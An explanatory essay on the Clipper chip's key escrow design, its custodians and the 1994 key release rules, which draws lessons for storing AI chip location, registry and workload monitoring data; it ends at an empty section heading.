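# Key escrow and the Clipper chip: lessons for escrowed custody of compute monitoring data

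## Key escrow and compute monitoring: the basic ideas

Key escrow is an arrangement in which a third party keeps a copy of a decryption key and releases it only under stated conditions. The best-known example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the US government proposed in 1993. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's key and would release the halves for a lawful wiretap. The government had abandoned the policy by 2000, but the idea has returned in compute monitoring. Officials and researchers now want records of where advanced AI chips are, who owns them and perhaps what they are computing, and such records would be worth stealing. If a government must sometimes read them, would splitting their custody avoid Clipper's problems?

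### Keys and escrow

Encryption turns readable data into ciphertext, which looks like noise to anyone without the right key. A key is a long number. If a cipher is well designed, its method can be public and only the key has to stay secret. Communication systems seldom use one key for everything. Two telephones usually agree on a new session key for each call, so someone who obtains that key can decrypt only that call.

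In ordinary escrow, a house buyer lodges a deposit with an agent, who pays the seller once the sale completes. The buyer and seller need not trust each other, because both trust the agent. Key escrow applies this idea to decryption keys. *A Taxonomy for Key Escrow Encryption Systems* (Denning and Branstad, 1996) describes a system with a backup way to decrypt data, which authorised people can use under prescribed conditions with the help of trusted parties who hold special recovery keys. These trusted parties are the custodians, called "escrow agents" in the Clipper documents. The authorised people need not be police; for example, a company may want to open the files of an employee who has lost a password.

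The recovery key is normally different from the key that encrypted the data. In Clipper, it was a key built into each chip that unlocked the session keys for all of that chip's calls, so the custodians did not have to store a new key for each call. Other designs in Denning and Branstad's survey use recovery keys that open a single session, or master keys that serve many users. When each key unlocks more data, the custodian has fewer keys to protect, but a thief can get more data by stealing one.

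### Two ways to split a key

If one custodian holds all the keys, a bribed clerk, a burglary or an improper order from a superior can expose them all. The usual remedy is split custody, in which no custodian can read the protected data alone.

Cutting a key in half is a poor way to divide it between two custodians, because each then knows part of the key. If the key is the four-digit code 4071, a custodian who holds "40" has only 100 codes to try, while an outsider has 10,000. It is better to give one custodian a random number, say 9358, and the other the number that produces the code when the two are added digit by digit without carrying. Here that number is 5723: 9 + 5 gives 4, 3 + 7 gives 0, 5 + 2 gives 7, and 8 + 3 gives 1. Each number alone is random and fits every possible code equally well, so both are needed to recover the code. Computers do the same with binary digits, and the method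 works for any number of custodians, all of whom must then cooperate.

The drawback is fragility. If a fire destroys one half, or one custodian refuses to help, nobody can recover the key. Threshold sharing deals with this by dividing a key into *n* shares so that any *k* of them rebuild it and fewer reveal nothing. For *k* = 2, picture a straight line on graph paper. The key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each custodian gets one point on the line. If the key is 7 and the line climbs by 3 at each step, three custodians receive the heights 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can lay a ruler through their points and read off 7, while a custodian with one point can swing the ruler to any height at all. A higher threshold needs a curve that takes more points to pin down. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime number, so that a lone share does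 not even narrow the guess.)

Raising the threshold *k* makes conspiracy harder but increases the risk that lost shares will make the data unrecoverable. With five custodians and a threshold of three, the data can still be recovered if two custodians disappear, but any three who conspire can read everything. If all five shares are required, all five custodians would have to conspire, but losing one share could make recovery impossible. Both approaches existed in the 1990s. Among the 29 products and proposals that Denning and Branstad compared, Clipper required both of its two halves, and several others accepted any *k* of *n*.

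Splitting a key protects it only while the shares stay apart. Whoever combines them has the whole key and may be able to keep a copy. Denning and Branstad listed some ways around this. A custodian can use the recovery key without releasing it and hand over only the session key, or issue keys that work only on data from a particular period. In threshold decryption, each custodian contributes a piece of the decryption, and the pieces combine into the readable data without anyone releasing a share of the key.

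### What compute monitoring is for

"Compute" is the processing power used to train and run AI systems, and compute monitoring means gathering evidence about the chips that supply it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the standard reasons why regulators focus on compute: large training runs need physical facilities that use a lot of electricity, states can deny advanced chips to a buyer, and arithmetic operations can be counted. Data and algorithms are much harder to monitor because anyone can copy them and send them abroad.

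The most pressing use at present is catching smugglers. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. Any such estimate is uncertain because it includes a guess about undetected smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces the controls, has trouble following chips because they may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the user.

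Some chip tracking is already under way. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, told "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The system covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It relies on signal delays and on telemetry, the data that a chip or its host computer reports about itself. Congress may soon require tracking by law. On 4 December, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the Chip Security Act had cleared the last obstacle to joining the annual defence bill.

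Compute monitoring could do more than detect smuggling. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup>. Ansari points out that both rules rely on the developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. States that agree to limit AI development would have a similar problem checking each other's claims. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that a party that suspects its rivals of cheating has a reason to cheat too, and that trustworthy evidence about chips could remove that reason.

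*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) sorts the checks an export regulator might run by whether they establish where a chip is, who has it, or what it is doing. Each type of check produces its own kind of record, and the records differ a good deal in what they would reveal.

### Location records

Location verification usually works by timing a signal. A trusted "landmark" server sends a challenge to the chip and measures how long the answer takes to return. Since nothing travels faster than light, the chip can be no farther away than half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light. An owner can delay the answer, which makes the possible area suspiciously large, but cannot speed it up.

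The server also has to verify which chip answered. It does this through attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its own identity and state. The chip signs with a secret key stored inside it, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature without learning the secret key. The record is reliable only if that key stays secret. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) warns that an adversary with physical access to the chip might extract the key, and proposes recognising chips by physical quirks of the hardware instead.

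An invented entry might look like this:

> Chip 7F3A-0291. 3 December 2026, 02:14 UTC. Landmark: Singapore. Round trip: 9 milliseconds. Signature: valid. Declared country: Malaysia. Result: consistent.

A delay of nine milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,350 kilometres of Singapore, which rules out mainland China but little else. This information would be useless to a burglar and of little use to a rival firm. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), says such a check reveals "nothing about what's going on inside the chip", or even its exact location. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, adds that chip operators already log more intrusive data, such as each chip's power consumption and temperature.

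This is true of a single entry, but the complete file would be more useful to an adversary. A foreign intelligence service that obtained it could count the monitored chips in each country and track the growth in the totals. A smuggling ring could see which of its chips had failed the check and infer which of its routes investigators were likely to know about.

### Registry entries

The check above needs a declared location to compare with the measured one, and that comes from a chip registry, a list that links each chip's identity to its owner and place. In the version that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) outlines, owners register their chips with a central regulator and every sale requires an update. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would start at the factory and add a history of transfers and a declared purpose. An entry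 of that fuller sort for the same chip might read:

> Chip 7F3A-0291. Model: Nvidia H200. Owner: Example Cloud, Malaysia. Site: Hall 4, 12 Example Road, Johor Bahru. Acquired: 9 June 2026, from Example Distribution, Singapore. Declared use: commercial rental.

This is far more precise than any timing measurement. A thief gets a street address and, from the neighbouring entries, learns what is in the building. The distributor's competitors get its customer list, and the cloud company's competitors can see how fast it is expanding. A foreign state could use the same list to choose targets for espionage or sabotage, especially if the list includes chips in military hands. O'Gara and colleagues say that government and military users have the most to lose from a leak, and note that computing hardware is already a major target for spies.

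Export enforcement gives a reason to keep all of this data in one place. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends that a single entity be responsible for knowing every chip's intended location, even after several changes of owner. That entity could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. The report also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Making one entity responsible makes sense for preventing smuggling, because responsibility gets lost along a chain of resellers. But it also creates a single database that would be a very attractive target.

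### Workload records

A workload record is telemetry that reveals something about what a chip was computing. A regulator can use it to help determine whether the chip was training a new model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. The regulator cannot determine this from the chip's location or from attestation. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current attestation tools confirm where a workload came from and whether it is isolated from others, but not how it uses the chip.

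Such a record can be quite plain. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia's data-centre chips already provide, taken once a second. One second might look like this, again with invented values:

> Chip 7F3A-0291. 3 December 2026, 02:14:07 UTC. Processor in use: 98%. Memory activity: 71%. Memory occupied: 126,300 MB. Power: 688 W. Temperature: 67 °C. Processor clock: 1,755 MHz. Memory clock: 3,201 MHz. Data sent to host: 220 MB/s. Data received: 1,400 MB/s.

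The readings contain no customer data and nothing from inside a model. From short runs of them, Rahman and Tajdari's software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine kinds of chip. Its accuracy was lower, between 43% and 87%, on the hardest unfamiliar workloads, including some that the researchers had disguised. They call the readings privacy-preserving, which is fair for the model's internal values and its training data, but anyone who stole the record could use it to recognise training just as a regulator could.

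This would be valuable to a rival firm. Suppose the stolen file shows 20,000 chips in a training pattern for 60 days. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, the run used about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The rival could then estimate roughly how large the coming model will be and when to expect it. A thief with no interest in AI could sell the same information to investors, and a foreign state could follow the pace of a military programme. O'Gara and colleagues also worry that developers who merely fear leaks may hurry to stay ahead of them and spend less effort on safety.

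Finer measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and sampled the current ten million times a second. With five seconds of data, they could distinguish between training, running finished models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They did not try to extract the models, but they cite researchers who have recovered the designs and internal values of neural networks from physical signals, and others who reconstructed users' text from traces of which parts of a model were active. The choice of what to record, and how often, therefore largely determines how bad a leak can be, before anyone chooses a custodian. These studies do not show, however, that one reading a second would reveal a model's design.

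### Holding keys and holding records

Clipper's custodians held the keys to people's encrypted calls, but not the calls themselves. A thief who stole both halves of a chip's key still had to intercept that telephone's calls, and could not recover past calls that nobody had recorded. A custodian of compute monitoring data may hold the data itself, so a single break-in could expose all the data the custodian has kept, without any interception.

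A regulator could bring chip data closer to the Clipper arrangement by encrypting the records, storing them in one place and splitting the key among custodians elsewhere. How well this would work depends on how often the records need to be read. A wiretap order covered a particular telephone for a limited time. A location system, however, has to compare every new measurement with the registry and update an entry after every sale, so ordinary software would need some of the data in readable form nearly all the time. Split keys suit workload records better, because a regulator could leave most of them sealed until it had a reason to suspect a particular operator.

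## 1993–1994: how the Clipper chip split its keys between two agencies

Clipper became public in April 1993, but the trouble began on 10 September 1992, when AT&T (1992) issued a press release introducing the Telephone Security Device 3600. The device plugged in between the handset and base of an ordinary telephone and encrypted conversations at the press of a button. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with 56-bit keys that the government itself had adopted in 1977. John Podesta, then White House staff secretary, explained in July 1993 that police had met little encryption until then because it was expensive and difficult. AT&T's device was about to change that. A memo from the FBI (1993) judged it easier to use than similar devices and put its price at about half of theirs.

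Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, hurriedly designed a replacement that allowed wiretaps. Blaze, a cryptographer who worked for AT&T at the time, adds that the government promised to buy a large number of the new model, at over $1,000 each, and that AT&T recalled the old one. Roback (1993), in *NIST Answers to Jim Bidzos' Questions*, calls AT&T's cooperation voluntary, which it could have been even with the promise of a large order. The NSA probably rushed the product more than the idea of key escrow. NIST (1994) told the Senate that key escrow had been in development for about five years, and Podesta dated the contract to design the chip to late 1991, months before AT&T finished testing its device.

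The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), issued on 16 April, presented Clipper as a voluntary programme. Two independent bodies would each keep a database of key halves, but the administration had not yet chosen the bodies. In February 1994 the Attorney General picked NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division. The government also made the design a federal standard for sensitive but unclassified telephone traffic. The standard was voluntary for both agencies and the public.

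*Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning and Smid, is the fullest account of the system and describes it as it stood in June 1994. Smid was then managing the programme at NIST, and Denning had reviewed its secret parts as an outside expert. The paper describes the safeguards in detail but does not estimate how well they would work.

### The cipher and the access field

Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA began designing in 1985, according to *Clipper Chip Technology*, a technical note from the time. Skipjack encrypts data in 64-bit blocks, using an 80-bit key and 32 rounds of scrambling. Its key is 24 bits longer than a DES key, so an attacker who tried every key would have 2<sup>24</sup> (about 16.8 million) times as many to try.

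The escrow scheme depended on the NSA keeping Skipjack secret. Anyone who knew the cipher could have written a program that used the government's strong encryption without escrowing the keys, so Skipjack was available only in chips built to resist reverse engineering. The secrecy also meant that cryptographers could not test it in public, as they had tested DES for years. Five invited experts examined it instead and found no significant risk of a hidden trapdoor or of a break by any known method. The NSA published the cipher in 1998.

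Each chip held three numbers that nobody could change after programming: a serial number, a device unique key, and a "family key" that was the same in every chip. None of these encrypted the speech. When two people wanted a private call, their devices first agreed on a fresh 80-bit session key. AT&T's model did this by exchanging public values from which both devices could compute the same secret. Each device gave the session key to its chip, and the chip produced the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), a 128-bit block that it sent at the start of the call. The LEAF had three parts:

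- the session key, encrypted under the sending chip's device unique key (80 bits);
- the sending chip's serial number (32 bits);
- a check value, which let the receiving chip test whether the LEAF was intact and belonged to this call (16 bits).

The chip then encrypted the whole block under the family key. The receiving chip already had the session key and could not extract it from the LEAF, but it would not decrypt the call until a LEAF had passed the check. This was meant to stop people from using Skipjack while withholding the LEAF, but the 16-bit checksum proved too short to prevent it.

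The session key was therefore protected by two layers of encryption. An investigator with the family key could remove the outer layer and read the serial number, which identified the device unique key to request. Only that key could decrypt the inner layer. NIST assured the Senate that someone who stole the family key could learn only serial numbers. If so, the contents of calls would have stayed private, but the serial numbers would still have shown which devices were communicating with each other and how often.

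A stolen family key could also have helped people evade escrow. *A bit more information on key escrow* (Bellovin, 1994) relays Denning's answers to questions from several cryptographers. Denning explained that the government kept the method of building a LEAF secret partly so that it would still be hard to make products that sent fake LEAFs if the family key leaked.

### A programming session

VLSI Technology of San Jose manufactured the chips, and Mykotronx programmed them in a vault-like room in Torrance, California. To prepare, each of the two custodians used a personal computer and a smart card to generate a random seed and a second random number, called a key number, with an officer's keystrokes and their timing mixed in. The officers sealed the disks holding these numbers in numbered, tamper-evident packages, locked them in safes, and carried them to Torrance when a programming session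 was due.

At least one officer from each custodian had to stay in the room throughout. If one stepped out, everybody had to leave, and it took both officers to unlock the door again. A representative of the facility operated the equipment. The session went like this:

1. The workstation combined the two halves of the family key, which the facility stored on separate disks.
2. The officers loaded the two key numbers. The workstation combined them into an enciphering key, whose only job was to protect the halves in storage.
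3. The officers loaded both seeds, typed some arbitrary characters, and entered a starting serial number for the batch.
4. From the seeds and the typing, the workstation generated a device unique key and a random first half for each chip. It computed the second half from these two by exclusive-or, an operation explained below.
5. The workstation encrypted both halves under the enciphering key. It wrote the first halves to four identical floppy disks and the second halves to four others, with each chip's serial number alongside.
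6. A programming machine wrote the serial number, the device unique key and the family key into each chip, at about 120 chips an hour.

Before leaving, the officers ran a program that erased the keys from the workstation and locked its hard disk in the facility's safe. Two officers from each custodian then carried its four disks back. Each custodian kept two disks in its main safe and two in a safe at a backup site, so that a fire could not leave the government unable to decrypt a chip's calls. Each safe had two locks and took two people to open. A custodian could not decrypt its own half without the other custodian's key number.

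This procedure differed from the official description in one respect. Under NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), each custodian was to generate its own half of the key independently, and Podesta had promised the same. The two halves could then have been combined for the first time inside the chip. In practice, a workstation generated the whole key and then split it, so during each session one computer held the complete keys to every chip in the batch. A corrupted program on that computer could have copied them all while the officers watched. The safeguards were a wiped disk, factory-sealed software and the erasure at the end.

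The cryptographers who wrote to Denning had a related worry that someone who stole the seeds could work out the keys for an entire production run. Denning replied that this was impossible because the keys also depended on what the officers typed and on a secret formula. But against an insider who knew the formula, the protection depended only on how much the officers typed and how unpredictable their typing was.

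### Why one half reveals nothing

Exclusive-or, usually written XOR, is the binary version of adding digit by digit without carrying. It gives 0 where two digits match and 1 where they differ. With 8 bits in place of Clipper's 80, a split looks like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| Device unique key | 10110100 |
| First half, chosen at random | 01101001 |
| Second half, the XOR of the two | 11011101 |

The key starts with 1 and the first half starts with 0. These differ, so the second half starts with 1. Repeating the operation on the two halves recovers the key. They differ in the first, third, fourth and sixth places, which gives 10110100.

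Now suppose a thief steals the first half and wants the key. There are 256 possible keys, and for each of them exactly one second half would fit. Four examples:

| If the key is | the second half must be |
|---|---|
| 00000000 | 01101001 |
| 10110100 | 11011101 |
| 10110101 | 11011100 |
| 11111111 | 10010110 |

A thief who steals only one half has no reason to think any value of the other half is more likely than another, so every key remains equally likely. Clipper's keys were 80 bits long, so the thief would still face all 2<sup>80</sup> possible keys, about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. If the government had simply cut the key in two, the thief would have had only 2<sup>40</sup> keys left to try, about 1.1 trillion.

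NIST was therefore justified in telling the Senate that one half provides "no information about the chip unique key". This depends on the numbers being truly random. Clipper's numbers were computed by a formula from seeds and keystrokes, and anyone who could predict the formula's output could have worked out the key without either half.

### Following one call

Suppose investigators suspect a smuggler who talks to a partner through a pair of Clipper devices. They get a court order for the smuggler's line and take it to the telephone company, which relays the traffic to a monitoring site over a leased line. They hear only noise, so they pass the traffic through a decrypt processor, a PC with a special circuit board that will not start without a physical key. Representatives of the two holders of the family key have each brought a disk, and the processor has combined the contents. It can now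 strip the outer layer from the LEAFs travelling in each direction and display both chips' serial numbers, but it cannot yet decrypt the conversation.

The investigators send NIST and the Treasury the serial numbers of the smuggler's chip and their own decrypt processor, with a certification that the tap is lawful, under release rules that the Attorney General issued in February 1994. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, they send this by fax. At each agency, two officers open a safe, find the right disk and copy the smuggler's half of the key, still encrypted, onto a new disk. Two officers from each agency then carry the copies and the key numbers to the monitoring site by hand. They check that the processor is the one listed in the certification and load their disks. The processor combines the key numbers, decrypts the halves and XORs them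 to recover the smuggler's device unique key, which has not existed outside the chip since the programming session.

From then on the investigators can listen almost in real time. At the start of each call, the processor removes the LEAF's outer layer with the family key, decrypts the session key with the device unique key, confirms the check value, and decrypts the speech. The unique key from the smuggler's device is enough to hear both people, because both devices use the same session key. It also decrypts any calls the investigators recorded while they waited for the disks.

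They needed all of the following:

| Item | Who controlled it | What it provided |
|---|---|---|
| A tap on the line | The telephone company, under a court order | The encrypted call and its LEAFs |
| The family key | Justice Department and FBI, half each | The chip's serial number and the encrypted session key |
| One half of the device unique key, with a key number | NIST | Nothing by itself |
| The other half, with a key number | Treasury | With NIST's half, the session key of every call on that chip |
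| A decrypt processor | Law enforcement, probably the FBI | The secret methods for reading the LEAF and the speech |

Once assembled, the device unique key could be used to decrypt all of the chip's calls, past and future, including those the court order did not cover. Nobody could change the key. NIST said this was deliberate, because a user who could change it could block the government's access. An owner who was worried about the key could only buy another device.

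The time limit depended on deleting the key. The custodians' officers typed the order's expiry date into the processor, but in 1994 an investigator still had to give the command that erased the key. The custodians then received a confirmation, and if none came, they were to alert the Justice Department, which would investigate. This check would have caught an investigator who forgot to erase the key, but only after the order had expired.

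### Who did what

Five agencies shared the work. The NSA designed Skipjack and the LEAF, held their secret specifications and approved the chip manufacturers, but held no escrowed keys. NIST issued the standard, tested devices, managed the programme and held one half of each device unique key, while the Treasury held the other half. The Justice Department sponsored the system, audited the release of keys and held half of the family key. The FBI held the other half of the family key and was the first agency to use the system. NIST expected the FBI to keep the few decrypt processors centrally and lend them out.

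Denning and Smid describe further rules to keep these jobs separate. The custodians' officers watched the programming of chips but could not program any. They loaded key halves into a decrypt processor but never possessed the processor itself, and they did not receive the family key because they had no need to read a LEAF. The people who programmed chips could not serve as custodians or investigators. The programme manager could access key halves only with a custodian's officer present.

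In May 1993 Roback estimated that stealing a key would take three conspirators, one at each custodian and one who knew the chip's serial number. The 1994 procedures raised that number by requiring two people for every safe, and the thieves would still have needed a tap and a decrypt processor. Roback also wrote that nobody at Mykotronx, the NSA or the FBI could compromise the system. That is harder to accept for Mykotronx, because complete keys passed through the workstation at Torrance.

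The division was also weaker than the involvement of five agencies suggests. The FBI is part of the Justice Department, so one department held both halves of the family key. At Torrance, both halves lay in a single locked box inside the safe, and one set had arrived by overnight mail. NIST and the Treasury were at least in separate departments, but both answered to the President. Splitting the keys between them protected well against a burglar or a bribed officer at one agency, but poorly against an order from someone with authority over both. By June 1994 the administration was looking for alternative custodians outside the Cabinet departments.

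### Floppy disks and the two-hour target

The couriers and floppy disks were temporary. Mykotronx programmed the first chip in October 1993, and by March 1994 the custodians held keys for 17,000 chips, according to Oldehoeft (1994), in *Report of the NIST Workshop on Key Escrow Encryption*. Until May 1994, the government could store keys but not use them, because law enforcement had no decrypt processor and the custodians had no procedure for releasing a key. That month, a single prototype processor and a manual release procedure became available. The custodians had still not released any keys when Denning and Smid wrote.

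In the planned "Target System", each custodian would store its encrypted key halves on a workstation and send them electronically to the monitoring site. The transmissions would be encrypted and digitally signed to prove who had sent them. When the court order expired, the decrypt processor would automatically erase the key and notify the custodians. The goal was to let investigators start decrypting calls within two hours of presenting a valid certification to both custodians. NIST estimated that the escrow facilities would cost $14 million to set up and about $16 million a year to run.

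Automatic deletion would have been a clear improvement on trusting an investigator to press a button, but the case for the rest of the plan is less obvious. Under the interim system, every release required at least four officers, two safes and a journey, and any of the officers might have noticed something odd about a request. The target system would have moved the key halves from disks in a safe to computers with an outside connection, and left much of the checking to software. Denning and Smid expected specially evaluated operating systems and strong encryption to compensate for these changes. Oldehoeft notes that officials had not decided whether the custodians would still need to attend programming sessions. The manual system's slowness was inconvenient for police, but it also made large-scale abuse difficult, and the two-hour target left little room for such delays.

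### Serial numbers without owners

The custodians' databases did not record who owned each chip. Podesta said that a custodian would hold only serial numbers and the matching key halves, and that a request for a key would identify the chip without naming the target of the tap. Denning and Smid's description of the disks agrees with this. The custodians also logged requests, so a thief who read the logs could have learned which chips were under surveillance, but not who owned them.

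The system did not need owners' names because each call carried the chip's serial number in the LEAF. Investigators already knew whose line they were tapping, and the serial number identified which key to request. Only the investigators' own files, and perhaps a shop's sales records, linked a chip to a person.

Even without names, the key database would have let anyone with a tap and the secret methods decrypt Clipper calls if both halves were disclosed. John Gilmore, an EFF board member, made this point by requesting the entire database under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records. NIST told the Senate that the law allowed it to refuse.

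A registry of AI chips could not leave out owners in the same way, because an export inspector would consult it to find out who is responsible for a chip.

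## 1994: the rules for releasing the keys

On 4 February 1994 Attorney General Janet Reno named the two custodians and published the rules under which they would release keys. These rules, the Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components in Conjunction with Intercepts* (1994), were the closest thing Clipper had to a custody contract. They came in three versions, for federal criminal investigations, state investigations and foreign intelligence.

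An ordinary escrow contract protects the person who makes the deposit. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the parties to a deal write the rules, and the agent must follow them, has no stake in the outcome and is liable for mistakes. The owner of a Clipper telephone had no say in the rules and no agreement with either custodian. In *The Metaphor Is the Key*, a legal analysis of the scheme, Froomkin (1995) calls "escrow" something of a misnomer here because the arrangement mainly benefited the government.

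### A federal release, step by step

Investigators first needed legal authority to tap the line, normally a court order under Title III, the federal wiretap law of 1968. The order also had to let them record encrypted calls and sort through them afterwards, because wiretap law requires agents to limit how much irrelevant conversation they intercept, and they cannot judge whether a call is relevant until it is decrypted.

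If the calls turned out to use Clipper, the investigators needed a certification from their own agency, or from the Attorney General or her delegate. It had to contain:

- the name of the agency conducting the tap and of the person certifying;
- a statement that the agency had the necessary legal authority;
- the date on which that authority ended;
- the source of the authority, such as a court docket number;
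- a statement that the calls used key-escrow encryption;
- the serial number of the chip;
- the serial number of the decrypt processor.

The National Research Council wrote that custodians would release keys on presentation of a court order, but the rules required only a statement that the authority existed and a way of identifying it, not the order itself.

The agency sent the certification to both custodians, and each then had to "release the necessary key component". Froomkin points out that the custodians had no duty to inquire whether the certification was adequate. They could check that the request came from someone entitled to make it and included the required statements. The rules did not require them to read the order or judge whether a court should have granted it.

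When an investigative agency had certified its own request, a lawyer from the US Attorney's office supervising the case had to send both custodians written confirmation "as soon thereafter as practicable". In *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994), the Department of Justice promised that a lawyer would vouch for the tap in every case, but did not mention that the key might already have been released. The rules set no deadline for the confirmation and included no instructions for custodians who never received it.

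The obvious reason for this order of events was speed, since investigators in a kidnapping may not be able to wait for paperwork. But in an emergency, officials can sometimes start a tap before a judge approves it, and Froomkin notes that the rules did not explain how certification would then work. The officer who decided there was an emergency could also be the one who asked for the key.

Investigators had to lose the ability to decrypt by the end of the surveillance phase, and they could not keep the key halves. The investigating agency, both custodians, the US Attorney's office and a Justice Department office in Washington kept copies of the certification. The Justice Department had to check that the tap was authorised, that only an authorised agency was using the key, and that access had ended on time. It also had to mention the use of escrowed keys in its wiretap reports to the administrative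 office of the federal courts.

Froomkin, who is critical of most of the scheme, thought this paper trail would discourage rogue agents. It would have been a stronger check if the auditor had not been the Justice Department, which would often have been auditing its own agencies. The FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, two likely users of the keys, both belonged to it. Although a judge had approved the tap, the rules gave judges no part in releasing the key.

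### State wiretaps and foreign intelligence

The state and foreign intelligence versions asked for nearly the same certification. They differed in who vouched for it and what happened afterwards:

| | Federal criminal cases | State cases | Foreign intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who certified | The investigative agency, or the Attorney General or her delegate | The chief prosecutor of the state or locality | An agency taking part in the tap, or the Attorney General or her delegate |
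| Who confirmed it later | A lawyer from the US Attorney's office, if the agency had certified | Nobody | A lawyer from the Justice Department's intelligence policy office, if the agency had certified |
| Justice Department checks | "shall" ascertain compliance | "may" make inquiry | "shall" ascertain compliance |
| Reporting the use of keys | "shall" note it to the courts' administrative office | "may" note it to the same office | "shall" note it to the House and Senate intelligence committees |

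State requests faced a stricter test before the keys were released. Only a chief prosecutor, usually the state's attorney general or a county's district attorney, could submit a request, so a police department could not certify its own. After the release, however, every check was optional. The wording on reports is especially weak, since the prosecutor "may" in any given case "desire to note" that investigators had used escrowed keys.

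Federalism only partly explains this. The Justice Department does not command state prosecutors, but it could have made a report a condition of receiving a key. It could also have required its own staff to check every state release, as they had to for federal ones.

Foreign intelligence taps came under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which has its own secret court. The rules for these taps looked as firm as those for criminal cases, but it was unclear whether they covered all intelligence work. Froomkin cites a meeting at which the NSA did not answer a question about whether intelligence agencies would get keys through the same custodians or by another route. The NSA later told the National Research Council that it would seek keys only for legitimate foreign intelligence targets. It also said that the key holder "must have some assurance" that the collection was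 authorised, which is much vaguer than a certification with seven required items.

### What two custodians could prevent

Splitting the keys protected well against a burglar or a corrupt clerk at one custodian, but much less well against a dishonest request. Both custodians received the same certification and neither had to verify it, so a lie that satisfied one would probably satisfy the other. If an investigator tapped a line illegally and invented a docket number, under the rules both custodians would send their halves of the key. The investigator would still need a decrypt processor, which would probably mean involving the FBI, and would leave records at two agencies. The missing confirmation from a government lawyer might eventually raise suspicion, but by then the investigator could have heard the calls. A second custodian would have helped more if it had checked something the first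 did not, for example by telephoning the court about the docket number.

Splitting each key between two custodians offered the least protection against an order from the President, to whom both custodians answered. Reno had issued the rules without public notice or comment, and Froomkin argues that the government could amend them the same way, even in secret. The President could direct the Attorney General to let the custodians release keys to anyone. That order would be lawful, so the safes, sealed disks and two-person rules would not have stopped it. The President could also dismiss the head of either agency for refusing.

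Froomkin imagines a future administration giving the keys to White House "plumbers", like the secret unit that carried out break-ins under President Nixon. Handing over the keys would break no law or regulation, and the plumbers would violate Title III only when they used them. The National Research Council raised a similar concern, citing past White House attempts to use the Internal Revenue Service, which is part of the Treasury, to harass political enemies. These arguments concern what the law would have allowed, and anyone who listened illegally would still have risked prosecution. But the public would have had to rely on that threat and on officials' restraint, because having two custodians would have added little protection.

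### The no-rights clause

All three versions end with the same disclaimer. The procedures "do not create, and are not intended to create, any substantive rights" for people whose calls the government intercepts. A defendant also cannot use a breach of the procedures to keep lawfully acquired evidence out of court.

The first part was already in a draft from September 1993. The clause left wiretap law unchanged, so a defendant could still challenge an illegal tap, but it meant that the release rules gave the defendant no additional protection. If the custodians had released a key without any certification, and the tap itself was lawful, the defendant could not have used their mistake to exclude the recordings. *Key Escrow Procedures* (1993), a mailing-list summary of the draft, called the clause the most ominous paragraph and said that it revoked people's rights to privacy and due process,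 which overstates its effect.

Suing the custodians would have been difficult too. Froomkin concludes that the victim of an illegal wiretap could sue the wiretapper under Title III but apparently had no remedy against the custodians, even if they were negligent or ignored their own procedures. The National Research Council adds that the rules set no specific penalties for violations, and that only Congress could have set them. Owners might also have struggled to claim that the keys were private, because a court might have treated their choice to buy a device whose key the government held as voluntary disclosure.

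The legal status of the LEAF, the block of data that carried the chip's serial number, was uncertain. Froomkin warns that if a court treated it as separate from the conversation, investigators could collect LEAFs with the kind of routine order they use to record dialled numbers, instead of a wiretap warrant. NIST told the Senate that agencies would read serial numbers only during authorised surveillance, but this assurance about officials' plans did not settle what the law would allow.

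Froomkin finds that a voluntary Clipper programme violated no statute or constitutional provision. Even if it had, nobody would have had standing to sue, which requires a direct personal stake in the case. Froomkin calls the constitutionality of compulsory escrow a "distressingly close question". The voluntary scheme's weakness was that so little law governed it. Congress had not authorised it, and the executive branch could change the terms after people had bought the telephones.

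### The government's defence

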